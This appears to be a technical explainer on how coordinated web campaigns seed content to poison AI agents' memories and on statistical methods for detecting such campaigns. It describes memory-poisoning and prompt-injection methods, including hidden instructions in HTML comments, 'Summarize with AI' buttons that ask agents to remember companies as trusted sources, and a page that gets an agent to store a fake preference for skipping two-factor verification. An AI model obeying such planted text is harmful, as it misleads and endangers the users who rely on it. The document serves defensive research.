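# Detecting coordinated campaigns that seed public content to poison AI agents' memories

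## How planted web content can end up in an AI agent's memory

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that can search, read pages, use tools and act over several steps. Many agents also have agent memory, which is text or records kept after a session ends that the agent can retrieve in later ones. Some of that text comes from the public web, so people who want to influence an agent's advice or actions have a reason to publish content where agents are likely to retrieve it. Publishing content for this purpose is called seeding.

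In a hypothetical case, a marketing firm runs six review sites under different names, all praising a little-known packaging supplier. A manufacturer asks its purchasing agent to compare suppliers. The agent searches the web, opens two of the six sites and saves a note to its memory that the supplier is reliable and delivers fast. Five weeks later, another employee needs boxes in a hurry, and the agent recommends the supplier based on the note. That employee never sees the review sites, and the note stays in the agent's memory even if the firm has since taken them down.

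Security researchers use the term "memory poisoning" for what happened to the agent. Microsoft (2026) defines it as an outsider injecting unauthorized instructions or "facts" into an AI assistant's memory. The term should also cover biased content, because a slanted note can mislead an agent just as a false one can. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of software security risks, treats memory and context poisoning as a separate risk for agents because the corrupted text persists and affects later behavior (*Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, 2026).

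The marketing firm engaged in coordinated inauthentic behavior, in which accounts or sites act together while hiding who runs them or that they are connected. The term comes from social platforms. In its *Inauthentic Behavior* policy, Meta reserves it for sophisticated operations in which false identities are central and the operators work to evade detection or to appear authentic. An earlier version also required that the operators mainly seek to manipulate public debate. The packaging campaign would not have met that condition, but Meta has since dropped it. Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues (2025) treat coordination, inauthenticity and harm as separate properties in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter*. Activists often coordinate under their own names, so proof of coordination does not by itself establish deceit. One person with one fake account is inauthentic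 without coordinating with anybody.

### From publication to action

Six things have to happen for a planted page to influence an agent through its memory. Someone publishes the page, an agent retrieves it, the agent reads it, some of the content goes into memory, the agent recalls that content in a later session, and the content changes an answer or action.

It is easy to pay someone to publish content aimed at AI assistants. Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the business of writing and placing content so that assistants retrieve, cite or recommend it. *GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces one such business in China. A client pays a GEO vendor, which publishes promotional articles through accounts it controls on platforms where anyone can post without editorial review. Assistants then find those articles when people ask what to buy.

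Retrieval is the step in which an agent fetches material that matches a question or task, usually through a web search. To be retrieved, a planted page has to answer something people ask and be on a site that the agent's search tool covers, so vendors choose platforms that meet this second condition. Baidu, for example, runs both an assistant and Baijiahao, a self-publishing platform whose articles Baidu's search engine can retrieve. An agent may not read everything it retrieves. It may get twenty results and open two. Investigators use the term "exposure" for cases where an agent retrieves or cites planted content, whether or not it treats any of it as true or stores it.

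The write to memory can happen in four ways, according to Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*:

- Text in the page tells the agent to remember something, and the agent stores exactly that.
- The agent's standing instructions from its developer tell it to save whatever seems relevant, and the model judges that the content qualifies.
- The session ends or grows too long for the model to handle at once, so the agent condenses the history into a summary and keeps the summary. Engineers call this compaction.
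- The agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure, along with any step that came from planted content.

The note about the packaging supplier could have come about in the second way or the third. Compaction matters particularly for coordinated campaigns because, as Dash and colleagues point out, a model writing a summary treats repetition as a sign of importance, whether the sentences are identical or paraphrase the same claim. If six sites carry the same praise, the agent is more likely to open at least one of them, and if it opens several, the praise is more likely to survive into the summary.

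*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle with two formulas. After session t, the memory is Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ), where τₜ is the record of the session, including everything the agent's tools returned, and U is whatever extracting, merging and rewriting the memory system does. When the user makes a new request xₜ₊₁, the agent receives cₜ₊₁ = ρ(Mₜ, xₜ₊₁), where ρ is the system's method of searching its memory. An attacker who plants a web page controls one fragment of τₜ, but does not control U, ρ or the user's next request.

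How much web content reaches an agent's memory depends on the product. OpenAI's Atlas browser had an opt-in feature called browser memories, which let ChatGPT keep useful details from a user's browsing. OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on August 9, 2026 and moved its browsing agent into other products. Memory has become more common, however. In *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*, Gangwar (2026) reported in June that OpenAI was giving paying ChatGPT users in the United States a new memory system, with free users to follow within weeks.

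Agents also differ in when they recall stored memory. Of the two agents that Dash and colleagues tested, HERMES loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves memory only when the model runs a search. An agent like HERMES would have the supplier note in context even during a conversation about holiday schedules, whereas one like OpenClaw would not use it until a request led to a search. Even with the note loaded, an agent may still recommend a different supplier, for instance because the first is too expensive.

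A campaign can fail at any of these links. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) counts an attempt as successful only if the agent writes the false memory, retrieves it and uses it, and warns that a correctly written false memory may never be retrieved. Multiplying the storage and influence rates that Dash and colleagues measured for plain false statements gives an overall success rate of about one in 200 on OpenClaw and more than one in four on HERMES. The size of a publishing operation is therefore poor evidence of its effect, and the same pages may have no effect on one agent and a considerable effect on another.

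None of these studies follows a real campaign's page into a real user's memory. Tang and colleagues stop at the assistant's answer, and the memory experiments start with text that the researchers themselves put in front of an agent. We therefore have to infer that a campaign's page can reach an agent's memory, but this is a reasonable inference for any agent that saves notes on what it reads.

### Instructions and claims

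Planted content comes in two kinds, which require different detection methods. The first is an instruction addressed to the agent. When an agent reads such text in outside content and treats it as an instruction, this is called prompt injection. It works because a language model reads its user's request and a web page as one sequence, with no built-in boundary between instructions and information. Dash and colleagues give the example of a web page that tells the agent to remember that the user prefers to skip two-factor verification, the second check at login. The agent stores this as the user's own preference and skips the check from then on.

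Planted instructions are often invisible to people. They can be hidden in HTML comments, hidden page styling or image metadata, according to The Decoder's report on a Google DeepMind study of traps for agents. Microsoft found ordinary businesses using the technique too, with "Summarize with AI" buttons that hid requests to "remember" the companies as trusted sources.

The other kind is an ordinary-looking claim with no instruction in it. In a second example from Dash and colleagues, a document on network administration mentions that re-entering one's password at an outside address is standard procedure for staying connected to the WiFi. The agent takes this for company policy and stores it as such. The praise on the six review sites and the paid articles that Tang and colleagues collected are also of this kind.

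A planted instruction can be recognized from a single page by words such as "remember" or "from now on", or by text hidden from human visitors, but a planted claim has no such markers. In tests by Dash and colleagues, the best of four prompt-injection filters caught 84% of the attacks with explicit markers but only about 42% of those without. A favorable review of a packaging supplier looks the same whether a customer or a marketing firm wrote it. Evidence that somebody planted it has to come from its relation to other pages, such as five more sites that started mentioning the same obscure supplier in the same month. Methods for detecting coordination therefore matter most when the content contains no instruction.

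Prompt injection and memory poisoning overlap, but either can happen without the other. An injected instruction may make an agent forward an email and leave nothing in memory, and a false claim can enter memory without an injection. David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia, interviewed in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), distinguishes them by how long their effects last. The effect of an injection typically ends with the conversation, while a planted memory may come back weeks later in a conversation the attacker has no part in.

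Memory poisoning differs from training-data poisoning, in which someone plants text in the hope that a developer will collect it and train a model on it. If this works, the text changes the model itself and can affect everyone who uses it, but only after the next round of training, and nobody can undo the change by deleting a line of text. A poisoned memory usually sits in the store of one user or organization. It can take effect the same day, and its owner can delete it once somebody notices it. One article could do both kinds of damage, and official usage blurs the distinction. Tang and colleagues note that China's internet regulator named malicious GEO marketing as a form of "AI data poisoning", although the operation they measured reaches assistants through live web pages.

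### A campaign without a human audience

On a social platform, influence spreads through people. Cinelli and colleagues traced how tweets passed between accounts in the month before the United Kingdom's 2019 general election. Coordinated accounts appeared closer to the start of retweet chains, reacted faster and drew in slightly more users than other accounts did. These accounts pushed messages through feed algorithms towards a large public, leaving retweets, replies and follower links that researchers could count.

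Investigators often judge influence campaigns by their spread and engagement. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) put one operation in the lowest category of a scale for how far a campaign spreads, because it stayed on one platform and most of its posts got little or no engagement. That rating makes sense for content aimed at people but would be misleading for content aimed at agents. Tang and colleagues mapped a network whose accounts had a median of nine followers on Bilibili, a Chinese video platform that also hosts articles, yet all nine assistants they questioned cited the network's articles.

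A campaign aimed at agents doesn't need followers or likes, because agents find its pages through search. Search engines have their own measures of a site's standing, which is one reason to publish on a large platform instead of a new domain. Timing also matters less. A post in a feed depends on readers seeing it soon, but an article can stay in a search index for months before someone asks a question that leads an agent to it. If the agent stores what it read in memory, weeks more can pass before it makes the recommendation. An investigator who looks for a reaction shortly after a burst of posts may therefore find nothing.

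The effect of planted content may show only in private conversations. Microsoft says most assistants let users view and delete stored memories, but what users see can be incomplete. Caswell (2026), in *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*, reported that OpenAI admitted users cannot see everything in this profile.

### Who can see what

Different organizations hold different pieces of the evidence. The company whose model wrote the text is easy to overlook, but it can hold a lot of it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, linked to the Russian network Rybar, that also produced posts for X and Telegram accounts with no overt relationship to Rybar. The connection was visible in the ChatGPT accounts that wrote the posts. OpenAI's June report covers two separate operations. The people running one, a campaign against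 American data centers, asked ChatGPT to polish work reports about avoiding detection on Facebook. The other operation, which criticized American tariffs and technology policy, had ties to a group of X accounts that seem to have posted nothing written by OpenAI's models, so OpenAI had to connect them to the operation through their public behavior, as any outsider would. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that such activity is seldom limited to one platform and sometimes involves more than one AI model.

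| Investigator | Can see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Content platform | Registration and login data, full posting histories, posts that users later delete | Accounts on other platforms; what agents store or answer |
| Outside researcher | Public posts, profiles and dates; answers and citations from test questions put to assistants | Who controls the accounts; real users' conversations and memories |
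| Company that runs the agent | Searches, pages fetched, memory entries and later answers, as far as its logs and privacy rules allow | Who published the pages and whether the publishers have a connection |
| Company whose model wrote the text | Prompts, drafts, uploaded files, links between customer accounts | Text from other models or from people; which agents read the result |

Tang and colleagues faced this division in their own work. They could learn who published an article from the accounts and what assistants cited from the answers, but neither source showed both who was behind an article and whether assistants used it. They therefore had to build a separate tool for each.

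In theory, the company that runs the agent is best placed to detect a campaign, because the later steps all pass through its systems. It would need provenance, a record of which page, user or tool a stored memory came from, but Dash and colleagues find no robust mechanism for tracking this in current systems. The company might find the note about the reliable supplier but be unable to tell which website it came from.

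Most investigations will therefore have to start from public material, using methods developed for social platforms. Signals that depend on a human audience, such as retweets and engagement, largely disappear when the reader is an agent. Signals that come from publishing are more likely to remain, because the operators still have to put matching claims on several accounts or sites, and a paid article has to name its client to be of any use. It is still unclear which social-media signals work when the readers are agents, and how much an investigator can prove with them.

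## Building a network of accounts and sites that act alike

One account that links to an obscure website proves little, but if two accounts keep linking to the same obscure websites, they may have the same operator. Much of the research on coordinated campaigns rests on this idea. A co-action is the same action by two accounts or sites, such as posting the same link or naming the same little-known brand. A coordination network is a graph that links accounts or sites whose actions are unusually similar. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020) used a procedure that many later studies follow or adapt:

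1. Choose a co-action.
2. Build a table with a row for each account and a column for each action, and count how often each account took each action.
3. Give rare actions more weight.
4. Compute how similar each pair of rows is.
5. Remove the links that chance could explain.
6. Look for groups among the links that remain.

The choice in step 1 limits which campaigns an investigator can find. A network built on retweets will not show a campaign whose accounts write only original posts.

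### Scoring how alike two sites are

Suppose an investigator has collected 1,000 review sites and counted how many name each packaging brand. Brand A is well known and appears on 400 sites, while brands B and C appear on four each. Sites 1 and 2 both name A and B, and site 3 names A and C.

The simplest measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of actions that two sites share by the number of different actions that either of them took. If S and T are the two sets of actions, then

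J(S, T) = |S ∩ T| / |S ∪ T|

Sites 1 and 2 get a score of 1. Sites 1 and 3 share one brand out of three and get 1/3, which seems too high for two sites whose only connection is a brand that 400 sites mention.

TF-IDF weighting (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a technique from text search, corrects for this. It multiplies each count by a factor that grows as the action gets rarer:

xₛⱼ = cₛⱼ × ln(N / nⱼ)

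Here cₛⱼ is the number of times site s took action j, N is the number of sites, and nⱼ is the number of sites that took action j at all. Brand A gets a weight of ln(1,000/400), or about 0.92. Brands B and C each get ln(1,000/4), or about 5.52. Cosine similarity then compares the two weighted rows:

cos(s, t) = Σⱼ xₛⱼxₜⱼ / (√Σⱼxₛⱼ² × √Σⱼxₜⱼ²)

Sites 1 and 2 have identical rows, so their cosine is 1. Sites 1 and 3 overlap only on brand A, and their cosine is 0.92² / (0.92² + 5.52²), or about 0.03. This figure depends on the version of the formula. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) uses ln(1 + N/n), which gives about 0.05.

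Cosine similarity doesn't account for how rare a shared brand is. Two sites that name only brand A get a score of 1, even if many other sites name it too, because the score depends only on the proportions within each row. In an example in the textbook *The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist* (2021), the highest cosine score was also the most common one. Researchers reduce the problem by dropping accounts with little activity. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks* left out accounts with fewer than ten retweets. Silva and colleagues required at least ten posts and ten different items for a given kind of action, which left about 10,000 of their 152,000 accounts. Such filters would remove a campaign that publishes two or three articles from each of many accounts.

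### Removing links that chance explains

The original procedure keeps a fixed share of the links, those with the highest scores. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks* kept the top 0.5%, and Cinelli and colleagues kept the top 1% in their study of the British election. This is quick, but it always keeps some links, even if no one coordinated anything. With 1,000 sites, the top 0.5% of all pairs is about 2,500 links.

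A null model provides a better cutoff by estimating how similar two accounts would be without coordination. The investigator lists every action in a table, with the account in the first column and the action in the second, then shuffles the second column. Each account keeps the same number of actions, and each action occurs as often as before, but any overlap between two accounts is now due to chance. The investigator repeats the shuffle many times, recomputing the similarities each time. A pair's p-value is roughly the share of shuffles in which its similarity is at least as high as in the real data.

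Repeating this for a whole platform takes too much computing, so Silva and colleagues drew 100,000 random comparisons for each combination of activity levels. They set p = (1 + β) / (1 + B), where B is the number of random scores and β is the number of those at least as high as the observed score. Adding 1 to β keeps the p-value above zero.

Their data on a Cuban influence operation show why activity matters. Two pairs of accounts had almost the same hashtag similarity, about 0.74. Chance would produce such a score less than 1% of the time for the less active pair but more than 90% of the time for the more active pair, because accounts that use hundreds of hashtags overlap heavily anyway. A fixed cutoff of 0.7 would have linked both pairs.

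The popularity of each action also matters. In *How null-model constraints affect statistical validation in projected bipartite networks*, Catalano and Mantegna (2026) linked countries that export the same products. Exact shuffling left 672 links. A faster formula that ignores how common each product is kept all 672 and added 860 more. When they linked ingredients that appear in the same recipes, the formula added none, because the recipes differed little in their number of ingredients. Brand names on the web are probably more like the exports, since a few are mentioned everywhere and many are hardly mentioned at all.

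Even with a good null model, some pairs of accounts will appear linked by chance if the investigator tests enough of them. A thousand accounts make 499,500 pairs, so a threshold of p = 0.001 admits about 500 false links even if every account acts alone. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the risk of any false link at 5%, the investigator would have to require a p-value below about one in ten million for each pair, and measuring a p-value that small takes at least ten million shuffles. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict and limits the expected share of false links among those the investigator keeps, for instance to 5%.

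*Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) used a null model, corrected for multiple comparisons, to link communities on Reddit and on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It linked two communities only if they had more users in common than their sizes and the users' activity would explain.

In the packaging example, two sites sharing one rare brand is weak evidence of coordination. If four sites name a brand, six pairs of sites share it. With 1,000 such brands, and every site equally likely to name each one, chance alone would produce about 6,000 pairs that share one rare brand, about 36 that share two and probably none that share three. An investigator should therefore pay little attention to a pair that shares one rare brand and look closely at a pair that shares three.

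That calculation wrongly assumes that all sites write about the same range of subjects. Silva and colleagues warn that their null model ignores topics, so shared interests can look like coordination. For example, twenty independent packaging reviewers will name many of the same small suppliers. Shuffling only among sites on the same subject would give a fairer baseline, though it leaves fewer sites to compare.

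A large campaign can also distort the baseline, which may make it somewhat harder to detect. If it owns 100 of the 1,000 sites and all of them name brand B, the weight of B falls from 5.52 to 2.30, and B also appears more often in the shuffled data. The rarest brands are therefore the best evidence for detecting small campaigns.

### Finding groups, and what happened on TikTok

Investigators can find groups in the remaining network in several ways. The simplest is to treat each connected component as a group, which includes every account that can be reached by following links from any other account in it. Community detection algorithms search for groups with many links inside and few to the outside. Investigators can also rank accounts by eigenvector centrality, a score that is high for accounts whose neighbors also score high, and keep only the top accounts.

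In *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2025) relied on centrality. They analyzed about 793,000 videos about the American presidential election, posted by 238,000 users in August and September 2024, and built a separate network for each kind of behavior. They used TF-IDF weights and cosine similarity for most networks, and strict percentile cutoffs instead of a null model.

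In the network that connected accounts by identical sequences of hashtags, 68 accounts formed a group in August, each with a perfect similarity score to all the others. Their usernames began with the same presidential candidate's name, their videos had the same watermark, and more than a third of the videos used synthetic voices. Another group, connected by links to the same web domains, had 16 accounts in August and 33 in September and promoted a film about a different candidate.

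Other co-actions turned up nothing suspicious. TikTok users often build videos around someone else's, and those who used the same source were mostly expressing political opinions. Videos with similar speech had usually reused the same clip from a rally or a news program. A co-action is useful only if ordinary users rarely perform it by accident, which varies by platform.

Luceri and colleagues confirmed their groups by inspecting the accounts and videos. This check is convincing for 68 accounts with matching names and watermarks, but it doesn't estimate how many campaigns they missed, and they describe their result as a lower bound.

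### Combining several kinds of co-action

Campaign accounts may share links one week and hashtags the next, so a network based on one co-action can miss part of the group. Luceri and colleagues kept their networks separate and compared the groups afterwards. They found one September group through posting times, and only 38.2% of its accounts had also turned up through hashtags. They left merging the signals to future work.

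The easiest way to merge networks is to take their union, which links two accounts if any of the networks links them. *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024) used this rule to combine links within platforms with links between them. A union catches accounts that coordinate in only one way, but it also keeps the accidental links from every network. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, point out that operators can exploit this by having their accounts perform many irrelevant actions alongside random users.

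Iannucci and colleagues instead use a multiplex network, which has the same accounts in every layer and a separate layer for each kind of co-action. Within a layer, each shared action adds 1/(n − 1) to the link between two accounts, where n is the number of accounts that took the action. In the packaging example, sharing brand A would add 1/399 and sharing brand B would add 1/3. The full formula also gives less weight to actions far apart in time. The Leiden community detection algorithm then searches all the layers together for groups.

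They compared 20 methods on 26 datasets from Twitter, each of which mixes accounts from a known influence operation with ordinary ones. On a score that rewards large groups made up mostly of campaign accounts, the multiplex method had the best average rank, 3.12. A much simpler method, which looks for accounts that mention the same users at about the same time, was close behind at 3.38 and did better than the multiplex method across all six measures. Simple counts of shared retweets came last. The groups that the multiplex method found consisted almost entirely of campaign accounts but often missed some of them, perhaps because combining layers can split a group that appears whole in a single layer.

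Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026), in *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, counted the kinds of shared behavior that link two accounts. They studied the apps that accounts used to post, which Twitter used to show for each tweet. An API is an interface that lets software use a platform directly. In data from 43 operations that Twitter took down between 2018 and 2021, they found apps with names like "Twitter for I phone 0" and one group of apps whose activity rose and fell in the same hours.

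To see whether app use helps detection, the researchers built one network for each of six signals: apps, hashtags, links, retweeted users, retweeted posts and posting times. They shuffled each table 1,000 times, applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction and dropped connections that failed the test. An account's score is the largest number of networks in which it remains connected to the same partner. For example, an account that shares hashtags, links and apps with one other account scores three, but it would score one if it shared each with a different partner. The test is coarse because 1,000 shuffles cannot distinguish an overlap that would arise once in 2,000 shuffles from one that would arise once in a million. Still, it was stricter than a plain union, which connected at least 60% of all possible pairs in their data.

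Researchers often measure such rankings by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen campaign account ranks above a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Across the 26 labeled datasets, the median AUC was 0.56 without the app signal and 0.64 with it. Adding the signal improved the result for every operation except the Cuban one, but even an AUC of 0.64 is a poor basis for accusing any particular account.

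Silva and colleagues combine signals by multiplying their p-values. If a pair of accounts has a p-value of 0.1 for each of retweets, hashtags and links, no single signal is remarkable, but the product is 0.001. They then multiply the results for all of an account's partners to score the account. The signals depend on one another, since a copied post may repeat both a hashtag and a link, so the products are useful for ranking accounts but are not real probabilities. The mean AUC across nine datasets was about 0.75, with a perfect 1.0 for one Venezuelan operation and 0.34, worse than guessing, for an Iranian one. This average is not directly comparable with the 0.64, because Silva and colleagues used fewer datasets and ranked only accounts with enough activity to compare.

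Both methods work best when a campaign's accounts resemble each other in several ways, but in some campaigns they resemble each other in only one. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) merged networks for five signals (retweets, hashtags, links, words and images) and found no pair of users that coordinated through more than one of them. Counting signals would have given every account in the merged network a score of one. An investigator facing an unknown campaign should therefore examine each signal's network separately as well as any merged score.

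### From accounts to websites

The same procedure works for the open web once the investigator chooses what the rows and columns represent. Each row can be a domain, a named author or an account on a publishing platform, and each column can be a rare brand name or an outgoing link. *Extending the BEND Framework to Webgraphs* (2025) used links between sites to map a set of think tanks and the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian news sites. It assumed that the sites in each group had the same goal, so its measures describe known groups and do not find new ones.

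Websites also leave technical traces. Each site runs on a server with an IP address, its numerical address on the internet. The site usually has a security certificate, which lets a browser check the site's identity and may cover several domains. Many pages contain an analytics or advertising code that ties them to their owner's account with a company such as Google. Registration records give the domain's registration date and sometimes the name of the person who registered it. Each of these traces becomes a column in the table of actions.

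In *Glass Onion*, Graphika, a company that investigates online influence campaigns, traced a network of 43 domains from a set of X accounts. The accounts kept posting links to two articles critical of Falun Gong, a spiritual group that the Chinese government opposes, and Graphika worked outward from the domains that hosted the articles. Many of the 43 domains imitated outlets such as the *New York Times* and the *Guardian*. Twelve shared an IP address, and ten of those dated from December 15 or 16, 2020. Another nine shared a different address and dated from two days in June 2022. Some sites shared certificates with the Chinese marketing companies that supplied their images, and all the domains had the same page layout and folder structure.

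Graphika still found no strong sign that one operator ran the whole network. The source code pointed to 23 companies and three individuals whose servers supplied images or videos, and several of them apparently had permission to upload material to the same sites. Two sites that share infrastructure may therefore have the same supplier but different owners. Pote and colleagues found a similar problem on Twitter, where one commercial posting tool linked a Russian operation to an unrelated Venezuelan one.

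The TF-IDF weights help here as well. Thousands of unrelated customers may use the same large hosting company, so a shared host is weak evidence of a link, much like brand A in the example. Few sites share a particular server, though this needs checking. When Graphika looked up the address of the nine domains from June 2022, it found 90 more, which also appeared to imitate news outlets. If those 90 had belonged to unrelated businesses, the shared address would have been much weaker evidence.

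Advertising and analytics codes are usually stronger evidence, because the account holder receives the money or the visitor statistics. *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, found that a web agency's site had the same Google advertising code as several Russian-language news sites. *The networks behind the headlines*, by the investigation software vendor Maltego, started with six domains and found more by searching for their Google tag codes. However, an agency may put its own code on clients' sites, so a shared code does not prove who decided what to publish.

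Some traces help identify the people or organizations behind a network. DFRLab's *Polskanews.org* (2026) recovered email addresses from Gravatar, a service that attaches profile pictures to comments and identifies each user by a scrambled form of their email address. Graphika found a contract in which the commerce bureau of the city of Changchun hired a marketing company to place more than 50 reports in "international media." The contract listed the imitation outlets and showed who was paying, which no similarity score could have established.

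Evidence of coordination is stronger when both content and infrastructure link the same sites, because each kind of link usually has a different innocent explanation. *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives* (2025) grouped websites by the stories they spread and found a set of 338 with names like southindynews.com. Registration records showed that all of them used the same registrar, and further checks identified Metric Media as their owner. Independent local papers might run the same stories because they buy from the same news agency, and unrelated businesses might choose the same registrar, but 338 independent papers are much less likely to do both.

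Registration dates can also reveal a campaign. Caracas Chronicles' *The Network of Fake News Sites Amplifying Delcy* (2026) traced 30 fake news sites whose owners had registered all the domains within nine days, 14 of them on one day. An investigator could build a null model by shuffling registration dates among news sites of similar size and counting how often 30 sites with matching address patterns had dates so close together. Graphika and the other investigators judged such matches by experience. Their conclusions may well be right, but nobody can estimate their error rate, and the AUC figures from Twitter do not apply to websites.

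### Campaigns on other people's platforms

Infrastructure evidence depends on the campaign running its own sites. The packaging firm with six review sites has to register six domains, find hosting for them and perhaps add advertising codes. If it instead posts the same reviews through six Baijiahao accounts, the domain, hosting and any advertising codes belong to Baidu.

| Shared trace | Common innocent reason for a match | Available to outsiders when the campaign posts on another company's platform? |
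|---|---|---|
| Rare brand names | Both authors cover the same trade | Yes |
| Outgoing links | Both authors cite the same source | Yes, if the platform allows links |
| IP address or hosting company | The sites are unrelated customers of one host | No |
| Security certificate | One supplier manages certificates for several clients | No |
| Analytics or advertising code | One agency built both sites | No |
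| Domain owner or registration date | One reseller registered both domains | No |

Every account on the platform has the same host and certificate. Because all N accounts in the table share these traces, the weighting formula gives each trace a weight of ln(N/N), which is zero. The investigator therefore has to rely on what the accounts publish and how they present themselves. In the Chinese GEO network, Tang and colleagues linked accounts through client names, copied titles and bursts of posts on the same day.

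Login data would help, but outsiders see it only if the platform publishes it. Twitter's app labels were a rare technical trace of this kind that a platform made public. X has since removed them, so nobody outside the company can repeat Pote and colleagues' analysis on current campaigns.

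## Testing whether posts are synchronized

A network of shared actions does not account for when the actions happened. Two review sites that praise the same supplier on the same morning get the same score as two that praise it eight months apart. Timing adds evidence because independent writers often cover the same subject but have little reason to post about it within the same minute.

Investigators usually test for synchronization with a time window, counting two actions as a match only if they happen within a set period, such as ten seconds or one day. A short window finds accounts that one script controls but misses an operator who gives twenty employees a list of links to post during the day. A day-long window catches the employees, but it also matches everyone who shared that day's biggest news story.

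### Choosing the window

Published studies have used time windows from one second to one week. Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026), in *Setting the clock*, tested how much the choice matters. In 14 datasets of known influence operations, they linked accounts that reposted the same post within the same window. They tried seven window lengths, from ten seconds to one day. They then merged each pair of neighboring windows, searched the result for groups of accounts, and compared those groups with the list of accounts known to belong to the campaign.

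With short windows, the groups dominated by campaign accounts contained few other users, but longer windows brought in more ordinary users. How often such groups appeared depended on the campaign. In the datasets labeled Egypt/UAE and Ghana/Nigeria, more than 80% of windows contained one, even when the windows were short. In the Armenian dataset and one of the two Venezuelan ones, hardly any short windows did, so an investigator using only ten-second windows would have found very little in those two datasets.

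The precision figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because Panayiotou and colleagues calculated them only for windows in which campaign accounts made up the majority of at least one group. An investigator without a list of known campaign accounts can't identify those windows.

They also tested overlapping windows. Without overlap, posts at 11:59:58 and 12:00:02 can fall into different windows although they are four seconds apart. Overlap made almost no difference to the results, perhaps because merging neighboring windows had already solved most of this problem.

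The multiplex method of Iannucci and colleagues replaces the cutoff with a weight of e^(−βΔt) on each match, where Δt is the gap between the two actions and β sets how fast the weight falls. With β at 0.1 per minute, a match keeps 90% of its weight at a gap of one minute and about 0.2% at a gap of one hour. For each kind of action, the researchers chose the β that divided the network most cleanly into groups. Their retweet network had an average rank of 5.85 among the 20 methods they compared, while fixed rules that looked for retweets within 10, 30 or 60 seconds of the original post averaged between 11 and 14.

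### What chance would produce

Suppose two accounts each post 20 times a day at random times. A post by one account matches a post by the other if they are no more than a minute apart, so each post has a two-minute span in which a match can fall. A day has 1,440 minutes, and the expected number of matches per day is

20 × 20 × 2 / 1,440 ≈ 0.56

That is about one match every two days. Ten matches in one day would be extremely unlikely by chance and need explaining.

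Two accounts may post at the same times for harmless reasons. If both post only during the same eight working hours, the expected number of coincidences triples to 1.67. If both follow the same football team, they will post together whenever it scores. The null model of Silva and colleagues shuffles which account took which action, but a timing test has to shuffle when the actions happened. The investigator must decide which ordinary patterns that shuffle should preserve.

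In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) measured the average wait between one account's action and another's next action for every item both accounts acted on. They then compared this average with the average in 100 randomized versions of the data, so they didn't need a fixed time window.

| New times come from | Ordinary pattern preserved | Ordinary pattern that can still look like coordination |
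|---|---|---|
| The whole period of the data | Number of actions | Daily rhythms, reactions to the same event |
| The period in which the account was active | When the account started and stopped | Daily rhythms, reactions to the same event |
| The account's usual hours on that day of the week | The account's daily and weekly rhythm | Reactions to the same event |
| The times at which all accounts acted on that item | The item's rise and fall in popularity | Two accounts keeping the same hours |

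In tests on 26 labeled operations and seven kinds of action, the choice of null model changed whether an operation appeared detectable for most of the seven kinds. The search algorithms also returned groups significantly denser than chance when they had not found the operation. A tight cluster of synchronized accounts is therefore weak evidence of a campaign, even if its p-value is small.

Iannucci and colleagues also derived how strong synchrony must be before any test can find a group. Let n be the number of accounts and k the number in the group. For each pair, take −ln p, which averages 1 if the accounts act independently, and let μ be the amount by which the average inside the group exceeds 1. For a small group, the limit is roughly

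μ = √(2 ln(n/k) / (k − 1))

Below the detection limit, the false-alarm rate and the miss rate of any test add up to at least 0.34. For 20 accounts among 1,000, the limit is 0.64, which corresponds to a typical p-value of about 0.19 for each pair in the group. For six accounts, it is 1.43, or a typical p-value of about 0.09. Small campaigns therefore have to be much more tightly synchronized to be detectable by timing alone. Combining M independent kinds of action of equal strength lowers the limit by a factor of √M.

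### Agents that wake on a schedule

These baselines come from research on people, and AI agents time their posts differently. The clearest example is Moltbook, the forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Most of its agents run on OpenClaw, whose "heartbeat" feature wakes an agent at regular intervals to read the forum, decide whether to post and go dormant again. In its instruction file, Moltbook told agents to wait at least four hours between visits, but owners can choose other schedules. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) set its agents to wake every 20 minutes.

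Agents with unrelated owners can post in sync simply because their schedulers wake them at the same times. For example, two owners might both set their agents to wake every four hours, starting at midnight. If both agents post every time, they match six times a day. A baseline of random times predicts only 6 × 6 × 2 / 1,440, or 0.05 matches a day, so a test that used it would flag the pair as coordinated within a day. A baseline that keeps each agent's usual hours but randomizes its posting times within the hour is hardly better, predicting about 0.2. If the schedule is a popular default setting, thousands of agents could be synchronized this way.

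A baseline for agents therefore has to preserve each account's posting schedule to the minute. One way is to leave every timestamp in place and shuffle the content among each agent's own posts. The test is whether two agents make the same claim at the same wake-up more often than their schedules would explain. Over 30 days, an agent on a four-hour schedule wakes 180 times. If two such agents each mention a packaging supplier five times, the expected number of shared wake-ups by chance is 5 × 5 / 180, or about 0.14. The probability that all five coincide by chance is about 1 in 1.5 billion. The investigator would still have to check whether the supplier was in the news on those days, since both agents might have read the same story.

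### Four accounts that commented together

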